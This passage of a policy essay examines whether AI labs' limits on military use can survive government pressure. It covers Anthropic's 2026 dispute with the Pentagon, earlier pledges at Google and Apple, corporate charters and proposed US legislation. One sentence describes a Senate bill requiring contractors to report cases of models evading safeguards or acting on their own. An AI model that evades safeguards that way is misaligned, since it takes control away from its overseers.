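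In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, because both leaders may have promised not to back down. The Pentagon had tied its own hands by February 2026, because Hegseth could not exempt Anthropic from his "any lawful use" order without an embarrassing retreat.

Some political scientists doubt that audiences punish leaders much for inconsistency. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders usually avoid clear commitments, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. If they are right, a lab's pledge has force only while its staff and customers still agree with it.

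### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The contract was small, though internal emails suggested it could grow to $250 million a year. After employees learned of the work, about 4,000 signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned.

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

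Google's staff forced the company to make the pledge, and the company lost a chance at a much larger contract because of it. The pledge did not stop the Pentagon, because other companies took over Maven, the system through which the military later used Claude. Some officials criticized Google, but the government did not threaten to blacklist it.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then Google had been returning to military work for years, and in 2022 it had won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract.

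Some Google employees objected in 2025, but they could not repeat what their colleagues had done in 2018. Google had fired about 50 workers in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Threats to resign were weaker too, because engineers who disliked military work had fewer places to go. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

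### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The order required Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, refused in an open letter to customers, and other large technology companies supported Apple in court.

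Apple held out even though 51% of Americans in a Pew survey that month said it should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not. It sold phones all over the world, many of its customers valued privacy, and the US government was a minor customer, so Apple could lose far more by weakening its phones than by offending the FBI.

The government asked for a postponement the day before the court hearing. A week later it withdrew the case because another company had found a way into the phone. No higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Apple kept its promise not to write the software, but the FBI still got into the phone, much as the Pentagon got its drone analysis without Google.

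Apple may have been more flexible in private. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to encrypt iCloud backups fully after the FBI objected, though it could not establish that the objection was the reason. Apple had not announced the plan, so dropping it broke no public promise. Apple introduced the feature in 2022, and Britain later demanded access to the data it protected. A pledge makes it harder for a company to back out of what it has announced, but has little effect on what the company privately decides not to do.

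### Pledges lost to competition

Anthropic's best-known safety pledge, made in 2023, was to pause training or deployment of a model if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026, in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, it replaced this with a weaker commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Within a few days of this change, Anthropic also refused to give up its two contractual red lines.

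The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, so it has a reason to look for backsliding, but the changes appear in the companies' own documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had put anything durable in its place.

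| Pledge | Result | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no military use | Dropped in January 2024 | Demand from military customers |
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Dropped in February 2025 | Competition and demand from military customers |
| Anthropic: pause if safety measures are not ready | Weakened in February 2026 | Competition |
| Anthropic: most of its other limits on Pentagon use | Conceded in negotiations from fall 2025 | The Pentagon, as a customer |
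| Apple: no software to break into its own phones | Kept in 2016 | A court order |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Kept in 2026 | The Pentagon's threats |

In these six cases, companies dropped pledges because of competition or for an attractive customer, and kept them when governments made open threats. That is too few cases to establish a rule, and the sample is biased because a company that gives in to a private threat is unlikely to announce it. A company that has given in to a government might also prefer to blame competition.

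Still, there are good reasons to expect the pattern. A lab that pauses alone falls further behind its rivals every day, and they may build the dangerous model anyway. But a lab can refuse on its own to take part in mass surveillance, even if it can't prevent the surveillance. An ultimatum also gives employees and customers a deadline to watch and an opponent to rally against, whereas a lab that revises its own safety framework chooses when to do it and how to explain it.

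The two pressures overlap, because a government's threat to leave is stronger when a competitor is willing to do the work. Anthropic's pause pledge may also have been the harder promise to keep, because the company could have lost its place among the leading labs by pausing.

### How well companies keep their promises

Outside researchers have tried to measure compliance with two sets of pledges that labs made to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) covers the promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting security flaws, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

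The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues gave no credit where they found no public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the companies do little model development, so the commitment barely applied to them. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledge. The uncertainty is itself a finding, because the White House created no way to monitor the commitments, and an audience can't punish a breach it can't detect.

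The record on the 2024 Seoul commitments is similar. Sixteen companies signed originally and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each promised to publish a safety framework, which was the easiest commitment to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 had not. In July 2026, two of the seven signatories that the Future of Life Institute graded, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, still had no published framework.

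Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks.

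Whether a promise binds depends more on its wording than on the scores. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something, so the company loses little by doing nothing. The Seoul text in AGORA also lets companies change their approach if they explain why, so a company can weaken its framework and still comply.

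None of these scores measures whether a company would resist government pressure. Governments wanted the White House and Seoul commitments, so a company could score 100% and still accept "all lawful uses".

### What publicity did in 2026

Anthropic's refusal won it customers. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* reported that within days the Claude app overtook ChatGPT to reach first place in Apple's App Store. OpenAI published part of its contract, its executives answered questions on X, and it soon added wording on purchased data. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

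OpenAI's case is the best evidence that the public can punish a lab for a weak red line. OpenAI had publicly said it opposed mass surveillance, so critics could compare that statement with the contract clause. But the App Store ranking measures recent downloads, not lasting revenue, and OpenAI kept the contract. The criticism changed the contract's terms within three days, when attention was at its highest. Consumers seem less likely to follow later amendments to a classified agreement.

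People may also misunderstand what a lab has promised. In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude that directs the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the constitution did not cover specialized models, and that Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. The protections against military misuse were in a contract that the public could not read.

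The same problem arose over a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Asked about Claude's possible role, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used it, but that this use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute cites the exchange in its account of military AI. Amodei's answer may have been accurate, since the red line concerned weapons that act without a human decision, but someone who had switched to Claude to avoid supporting AI in war might still have felt misled.

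Publicity also made the dispute with the government worse. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's public criticism had prompted the government's retaliation. The D.C. Circuit, in the case before it, blamed the company's refusal itself. Lin also noted that Michael and Amodei both complained in emails about the "noise" from news coverage. She thought the record plausibly showed that officials would have made a quiet deal once they had publicly punished Anthropic.

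To add both effects to the example, suppose again that breaking the pledge would cost the lab 80, but that publicity also provokes the state into taking away 100 more in other business. The threshold rises from 440 to 460, so the lab is slightly more likely to give in than if it had said nothing. If refusing publicly also wins it 50 in business from new customers, the threshold falls to 410. Publicity helps a lab hold its red line only if the cost of breaking the pledge plus the gain from new customers exceeds the extra punishment.

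Anthropic probably came out ahead by this measure, mainly because its commercial business was large. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter on average, or about 0.15% of that. Anthropic's growth had slowed, but Mowshowitz attributes this mostly to stronger competing models and complaints about Anthropic's models. A small lab that sold mainly to governments would gain much less from public sympathy.

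A lab can limit the risk by publicizing its rule rather than the negotiation over it. As Judge Lin noted, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years before the argument became public. A rule published years before a dispute still makes it hard for the lab to back down, and officials are less likely to see it as an attempt to embarrass them. The lab may still have to speak out if it gets an ultimatum, because its staff and customers can't support a refusal they don't know about.

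### What a charter can do

A company's leaders can abandon a voluntary pledge, so some labs have tried to build their purpose into the company's legal structure. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's operating company. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

Delaware's public benefit corporation law mainly gives directors permission to refuse money. A board could accept "all lawful uses" and argue that the revenue, or good relations with the military, would serve the public benefit in the long run. Delaware courts would uphold almost any informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people under surveillance could not. In a private company, the stockholders who sue must together own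 at least 2% of the shares.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. The company was calling itself a benefit corporation in court as late as May 2025.

Anthropic added a second protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, explains that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees could therefore replace directors who conceded a red line. However, contracts do not need the trustees' approval. The trustees would have struggled to replace a board in the three days Hegseth gave Anthropic, and would more likely have influenced the decision by telephone.

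The trustees might also agree with the government. According to the Future of Life Institute, existing trustees select new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The trust is meant to have expertise in national security as well as AI safety. The company's stated purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", does not mention surveillance or weapons. A conscientious trustee could believe that humanity benefits from a well-equipped US military. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

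A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and can appoint and remove the operating company's directors. It kept this role when the company reorganized in October 2025. A committee of the foundation oversees safety and security and can halt the release of a model. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the operating company's board, so they would often review their own decisions. It is unclear whether lawful surveillance by a customer counts as a safety matter.

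The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities, including the foundation, and both negotiated conditions before they let the reorganization proceed. They could sue if the foundation abandoned its mission, even under pressure from the federal government, because they answer to their states rather than to the president. But the mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" is vague, and a court would be reluctant to decide that one military contract violated it.

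| Structure | Who could stop a concession | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | The directors, or whoever can replace them | Stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by replacing the directors they elect | By Anthropic's 2023 description, the company and large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust's terms |
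| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's board, by replacing directors | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |

A board's legal power may not be enough to hold a company to its commitments. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was meant to protect the company's mission, used its power to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A board that tried to overrule executives on a military contract would need the staff's support. Staff have sometimes favored restraint, as at Google in 2018, when employees pushed for limits on military work.

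A lab could strengthen its charter by writing a red line into it and requiring the trustees' consent to any change. Its executives could then truthfully tell a defense secretary that they had no authority to change it. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a negotiator can gain strength from being unable to concede. The clause would also make it harder to correct a badly drafted red line or grant a sensible exception. It would not protect the lab from a valid order under the Defense Production Act, because a company's charter can't override federal law.

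### What a stock market listing changes

A public company usually has to worry about investors who want it to settle expensive disputes. Anthropic has arranged its shares to limit their influence. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and is selling only one to the public. A company owned by the seven founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

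Public shareholders therefore could not vote out the board for refusing a government contract. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That makes the red lines depend heavily on seven people. This arrangement protects the lab from impatient investors, but it also leaves a government with few people to persuade or threaten. Nolan reported that Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among its risk factors, alongside a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

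Investors can still react through the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit status. In Fearon's terms, a lower price at the listing is a sunk cost. It would show that Anthropic was willing to pay for its mission but would not add any penalty for conceding later. After the listing, employees who own shares would also see each day how disputes affected the share price.

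Anthropic could withstand a fall in its share price for some time. By Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand in October, but it had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. If it has to raise much of that from investors, their opinion of its disputes will matter even though they can't outvote the founders.

Listing a public benefit corporation's shares on a national exchange also makes it easier for stockholders to sue over the balancing duty. Without a listing, they need 2% of the company, which was worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. With one, they need only $2 million worth of shares. They could argue that the board neglected the company's mission by conceding a red line, or that it neglected their financial interests by keeping one. Courts would be deferential to the board in either case.

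Investors could also sue for fraud if Anthropic told them it was keeping a red line that it had secretly dropped. They would have to show that the statement was specific, that it mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They might not be able to show a loss, because the share price could rise on news that the company had resolved its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic might not have to disclose the concession, since a contract worth 0.15% of its revenue would rarely be important enough to report on its own.

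## Putting the limits into law, and whether a company should set them

A lab that keeps its red line can withhold only its own model, so the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. A law against the same use would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it bought from. An "all lawful uses" clause would then exclude that use, and no lab would need to insist on a separate ban. Courts can also order officials to stop breaking a law, but they generally won't order the government to stop breaching a contract.

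A law is also harder to undo. Hegseth set new terms for every Pentagon AI contract with one memorandum, while repealing a statute usually takes a majority in the House, 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature. Requiring all three to approve protects a law less when they tend to agree. If the House, the Senate and the president each had an even chance of favoring repeal and decided independently, the chance that all three favored it would be one in eight. If one party controlled all three and its members stuck together, the chance might be close to one in two.

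### England after 1688

Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the best-known historical case for this idea in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). England's Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, repaid the loans late or not at all, and dismissed judges who ruled against them. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million that he owed, mostly to London bankers.

After the revolution of 1688, the king could not raise taxes or suspend a law without Parliament. Parliament also took more control of his spending, and an act of 1701 gave judges job security. A king who wanted to default now needed the agreement of a Parliament in which lenders had many allies. By North and Weingast's figures, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

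Critics reply that interest rates don't fit this account very well. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for about four decades after 1688, and that wars explained much of the movement. Gregory Clark's *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) examined private returns on property from 1540 onward and found no break in 1688, which suggests that ordinary property was already safe enough.

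These findings weaken the claim that the new constitution quickly reassured everyone, but the government did borrow far more than any Stuart king had managed. The political scientist David Stasavage offers a plausible way to reconcile the two, arguing that lenders were safest when the Whigs, the party closest to the government's creditors, controlled Parliament. On this view, a legislature's veto protects the people legislators want to protect. The Americans whose location records a Pentagon office might search far outnumber those creditors but are much less organized.

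### Telephone companies in five countries

Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller asked a similar question about telephone companies in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994). Once a company has built a phone network, which is expensive and impossible to move, a government can please voters by holding prices down. Levy and Spiller concluded that investors needed rules that limited the regulator's discretion, obstacles to changing those rules, and courts or similar bodies willing to enforce them.

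| Country | Main legal device | How well it restrained the government |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A license containing a price formula | Well, because changing the license required the company's consent or a review by a separate competition body |
| Jamaica | A license guaranteeing the company a rate of return | Well, because the courts treated the license as a contract, with a final appeal to judges in London |
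| Chile | A detailed statute on how to calculate prices | Well, because the legislature could not easily change it and companies could challenge the regulator |
| Argentina | Mainly presidential decrees | Poorly, because a president could revise them and the courts were weak |
| The Philippines | A regulator with wide discretion | Poorly, because a company's treatment depended on its relations with the president |

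A statute was the best device in only some countries. In Britain and Jamaica, the party that wins an election usually controls both the government and Parliament, so it can rewrite a law quickly. A license that the government could not change without the company's consent was harder to get around. Chile divided power more widely, and a detailed statute worked there. By this reasoning, a lab should prefer a statute in the United States, while a lab selling to the British government might get as much protection from a well-written contract.

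Five countries are a small sample, and all the devices protected a company's income. A phone company knew when the government had cut its prices and had a strong reason to sue, but the people a surveillance law protects may never learn that someone broke it.

### What US law already forbids

Several laws restrict domestic surveillance by the military. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and FISA generally requires an order from a special court before the government intercepts communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the military from enforcing civilian law unless Congress has authorized it. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records agencies may keep about how people exercise their First Amendment rights. Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's intelligence manual add further rules, but a president or defense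 secretary can rewrite those.

None of these laws clearly stops an agency from buying location records and searching them with AI. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying much of this data. The Senate never took up the bill.

Congress has stopped a military program of this kind before. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness, which was meant to find terrorists by searching huge collections of commercial and government records. Congress ended its funding in 2003, although intelligence agencies continued some of the research under other names.

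Officials can also stretch a law in secret. For years, the National Security Agency collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned of this in 2013, and two years later an appeals court held that the statute had never authorized it. People who suspect surveillance have trouble challenging it in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications, or was about to. A new law would therefore be more effective if it also required agencies to log their searches and let an inspector check the logs.

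US law regulates autonomous weapons even less. The law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to any weapon, but no statute requires a human to approve each attack. The main safeguard is Directive 3000.09. It requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive is internal policy, not statute, as Rosen stresses in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

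Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. An earlier defense act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive, and the Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on waivers among the notable AI measures in the act for fiscal 2026. Rosen also points out that neither the directive nor Anthropic's red line covers AI that suggests targets for a person to approve. Militaries already use AI this way, and the law has hardly dealt with the harm to civilians that can follow.

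### What Congress might add

Any new limits would most likely come through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

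| Measure | What it would do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defense bill (S. 4784) | Put the review of autonomous weapons into law, ban AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and restrict AI surveillance in the US | A vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on July 14, and it was still a committee text in mid-October |
| House defense bill | Create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, among other measures | The House passed it on July 22 |
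| Kelly bill (S. 4682) | Require certification before the military fields weapons that can attack without human supervision | In committee since June 4, with substantial parts copied into the Senate defense bill |
| Gillibrand bill (S. 4656) | Ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, among other limits | Introduced June 2, and the Senate defense bill left out the targeting ban |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Make large AI contractors report on their security and on dangerous model behavior | Pending in the Senate in October |

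The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its weapons rules would not write Anthropic's red line into law. They would require each system to let people supervise and stop an attack, to record how it chose targets, and to fall back to manual control. They would also keep a later defense secretary from abolishing the review with a memorandum.

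The strength of a legal limit depends a good deal on its qualifiers. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) requires ways to intervene in an attack "when appropriate given system design", but only "to the maximum extent practicable". A designer could make intervention inappropriate by building a weapon too fast for anyone to supervise. Anthropic's lawyers had objected to "as appropriate" in the Pentagon's draft contract for much the same reason.

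Kelly's bill addresses one of the Pentagon's best arguments, Michael's example of an attack that leaves no time to seek a supplier's permission. The bill does not prohibit autonomous systems that intercept incoming threats, as long as human supervision is part of the design. A legislature can write that exception once, in public, for every supplier, so the military doesn't need a company's permission during an attack.

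Enforcement would fall largely to the Pentagon's testing office. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), considers putting the directive into law necessary but insufficient, because human oversight could become "ceremonial". An underfunded testing office would make that more likely.

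The surveillance provision could matter more to labs, but its scope is less certain. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. On its face, that would prohibit searching purchased location records from a city for people who fit a pattern. However, the Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. If the final text made an exception for anything "authorized by law", an agency could argue that it could analyze any data it could lawfully buy.

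The institutions that would make such a law durable also make it hard to pass. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reports that the bill stalled in July over a matter unrelated to AI. The House then passed its own version narrowly and mostly along party lines. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House had also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification bill. MeriTalk explains that if the Senate passes a version, the two chambers must still agree on a common text. On October 15, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should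 Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### Limits on designations

These measures would do less to protect a lab from retaliation. The Senate defense bill has a section on information about supply chain risk, but neither Kelly's bill nor the reporting bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would narrow the definition of that risk. In September, Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the D.C. Circuit had ruled against Anthropic. A lab now has to hope for a rehearing or a change in the law.

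Congress could make that change with one sentence saying that a supplier does not "manipulate" a product by openly negotiating a limit on its use, which is close to how Judge Henderson read the existing law. The Pentagon could no longer use the law to threaten a supplier for negotiating such limits, but it could still refuse to buy. It might reasonably ask for an exception for cases where a supplier threatens to cut off a system already in use.

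The Banks–Gillibrand bill would instead give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers. Vincent (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who can access their model weights, report incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. They would also have to report past cases of models evading safeguards or acting on their own. Regular reports could ease the Pentagon's fear of hidden changes to a model. But a lab that reported honestly would also give an unfriendly official material to justify a designation, unless the law restricted how the Pentagon could use the reports.

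### Turning safety pledges into duties

Lawmakers have moved faster on the labs' own conduct. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain material changes within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

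Some of the companies that promised at Seoul to publish a framework didn't do so. California's SB 53 now requires companies to publish one and to tell the truth about whether they follow it. But each company still chooses its own thresholds and can lower them if it publishes its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from weakening its pause pledge.

SB 53 gives a lab almost no help in resisting the Pentagon. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A lab therefore can't tell the Pentagon that California forbids it to accept "all lawful uses". If California did try to forbid this, it would probably lose in court, because a state generally cannot regulate how the federal government carries out its work.

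The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A lab must therefore meet these duties for a model it sells to German businesses, but not for a version it builds only for the Pentagon.

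The federal government may still cancel the state duties through preemption, which lets federal law displace state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of those laws. As of October, according to Vincent, Congress had still not passed broad rules for the AI industry. If Congress passes a weak national standard that displaces SB 53, publishing a safety framework could become voluntary again in the United States, although the European duties would remain.

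### Who should decide

This leaves open whether a company should set limits on military use while lawmakers have not. Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* makes the constitutional case for the government, which is that the people have given the state an effective monopoly on violence and the democratic process is the "sole arbiter" of how it uses that power. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut off money, but nobody outside a lab can remove its chief executive for a bad judgment about war.

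This argument applies even if Anthropic's principles are good. If one supplier may restrict lawful operations, so may a supplier with worse principles or with business interests in a hostile country. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying he did not want to be complicit in escalating the war. People who admire Anthropic's refusal may dislike Musk's, but both let a businessman partly determine a military decision.

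The government can also argue that Congress knows about the gaps in surveillance law and has declined to close them. The bill on purchased data failed through the ordinary legislative process, so a company that enforces the same ban by contract gets a result that its side could not win in Congress.

The opposing argument is that a company that declines to sell is not governing. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that limits on how customers use a technology are extremely common, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. A rule requiring every company to supply its technology for any lawful government use would force people to do work they think is wrong, and democracies usually require a statute for that.

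"Lawful" also means less than it seems when the executive branch interprets the law for itself, often in secret. The phone records program ran for years before an appeals court found it unauthorized. Much surveillance law dates from a time when watching a person took people and money, which limited officials even where the law did not. Amodei warned that AI could assemble a "comprehensive picture of any person's life" automatically and on a massive scale. Nobody could do that in 1978, so Congress did not choose then to allow it. Its failure to act since is weak evidence of consent, because most bills fail whatever their merits.

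A developer also knows things about its model that a general does not. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions "drive outcomes". If the developers share responsibility for those outcomes, they have some claim to refuse a use they expect to go wrong. This argument supports Anthropic's position on weapons better than its position on surveillance, because its concern about surveillance was that the model might do it well.

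Both arguments depend on how many suppliers there are. If several labs can do the work, one lab's refusal is an inconvenience to the government, but a refusal by the only capable lab can decide whether an operation happens. A limit is also much easier to defend if the Pentagon accepted it when signing than if a lab announces it after troops have come to rely on its model. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026), an opinion article by the advocate Chuck Flint, complains that vendors can change the rules after the fact and argues that agencies should settle control before signing. The article promotes a competing AI company, but the advice is sound. The advice also counts against the Pentagon, which had accepted Anthropic's two bans and later asked to remove them.

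### The wrong place to settle it

Some critics of both sides think a purchase contract is the wrong place to settle these questions. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the current system "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they settle its terms without the public debate that a statute is meant to get. If the military gets the model through another contractor's platform, the restriction may be in an agreement that the Pentagon never signed.

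Tillipman also sees a loophole in the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's amended ban on domestic surveillance. If an analyst asks a broader question and the answer happens to include profiles of particular Americans, the Pentagon could say it did not intend to monitor them. Rosen adds that neither company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, which worries US allies. The Pentagon and the companies had little reason to protect foreigners' interests in their contracts.

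These are good reasons to want a statute, but a lab still has to decide what to sign before there is one. Every contract needs a rule for uses that Congress has not addressed. An "all lawful uses" clause lets the Pentagon decide on those uses and a red line lets the lab decide, so neither is neutral. Until Congress acts, there is a reasonably good case for letting a lab keep a narrow, published limit, provided that the Pentagon has other suppliers and the lab cannot cut off a system during an operation.

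If the Senate's weapons rules became law, Anthropic could still argue that its model was too unreliable for an autonomous weapon, but it could no longer argue that Congress had left the question open.
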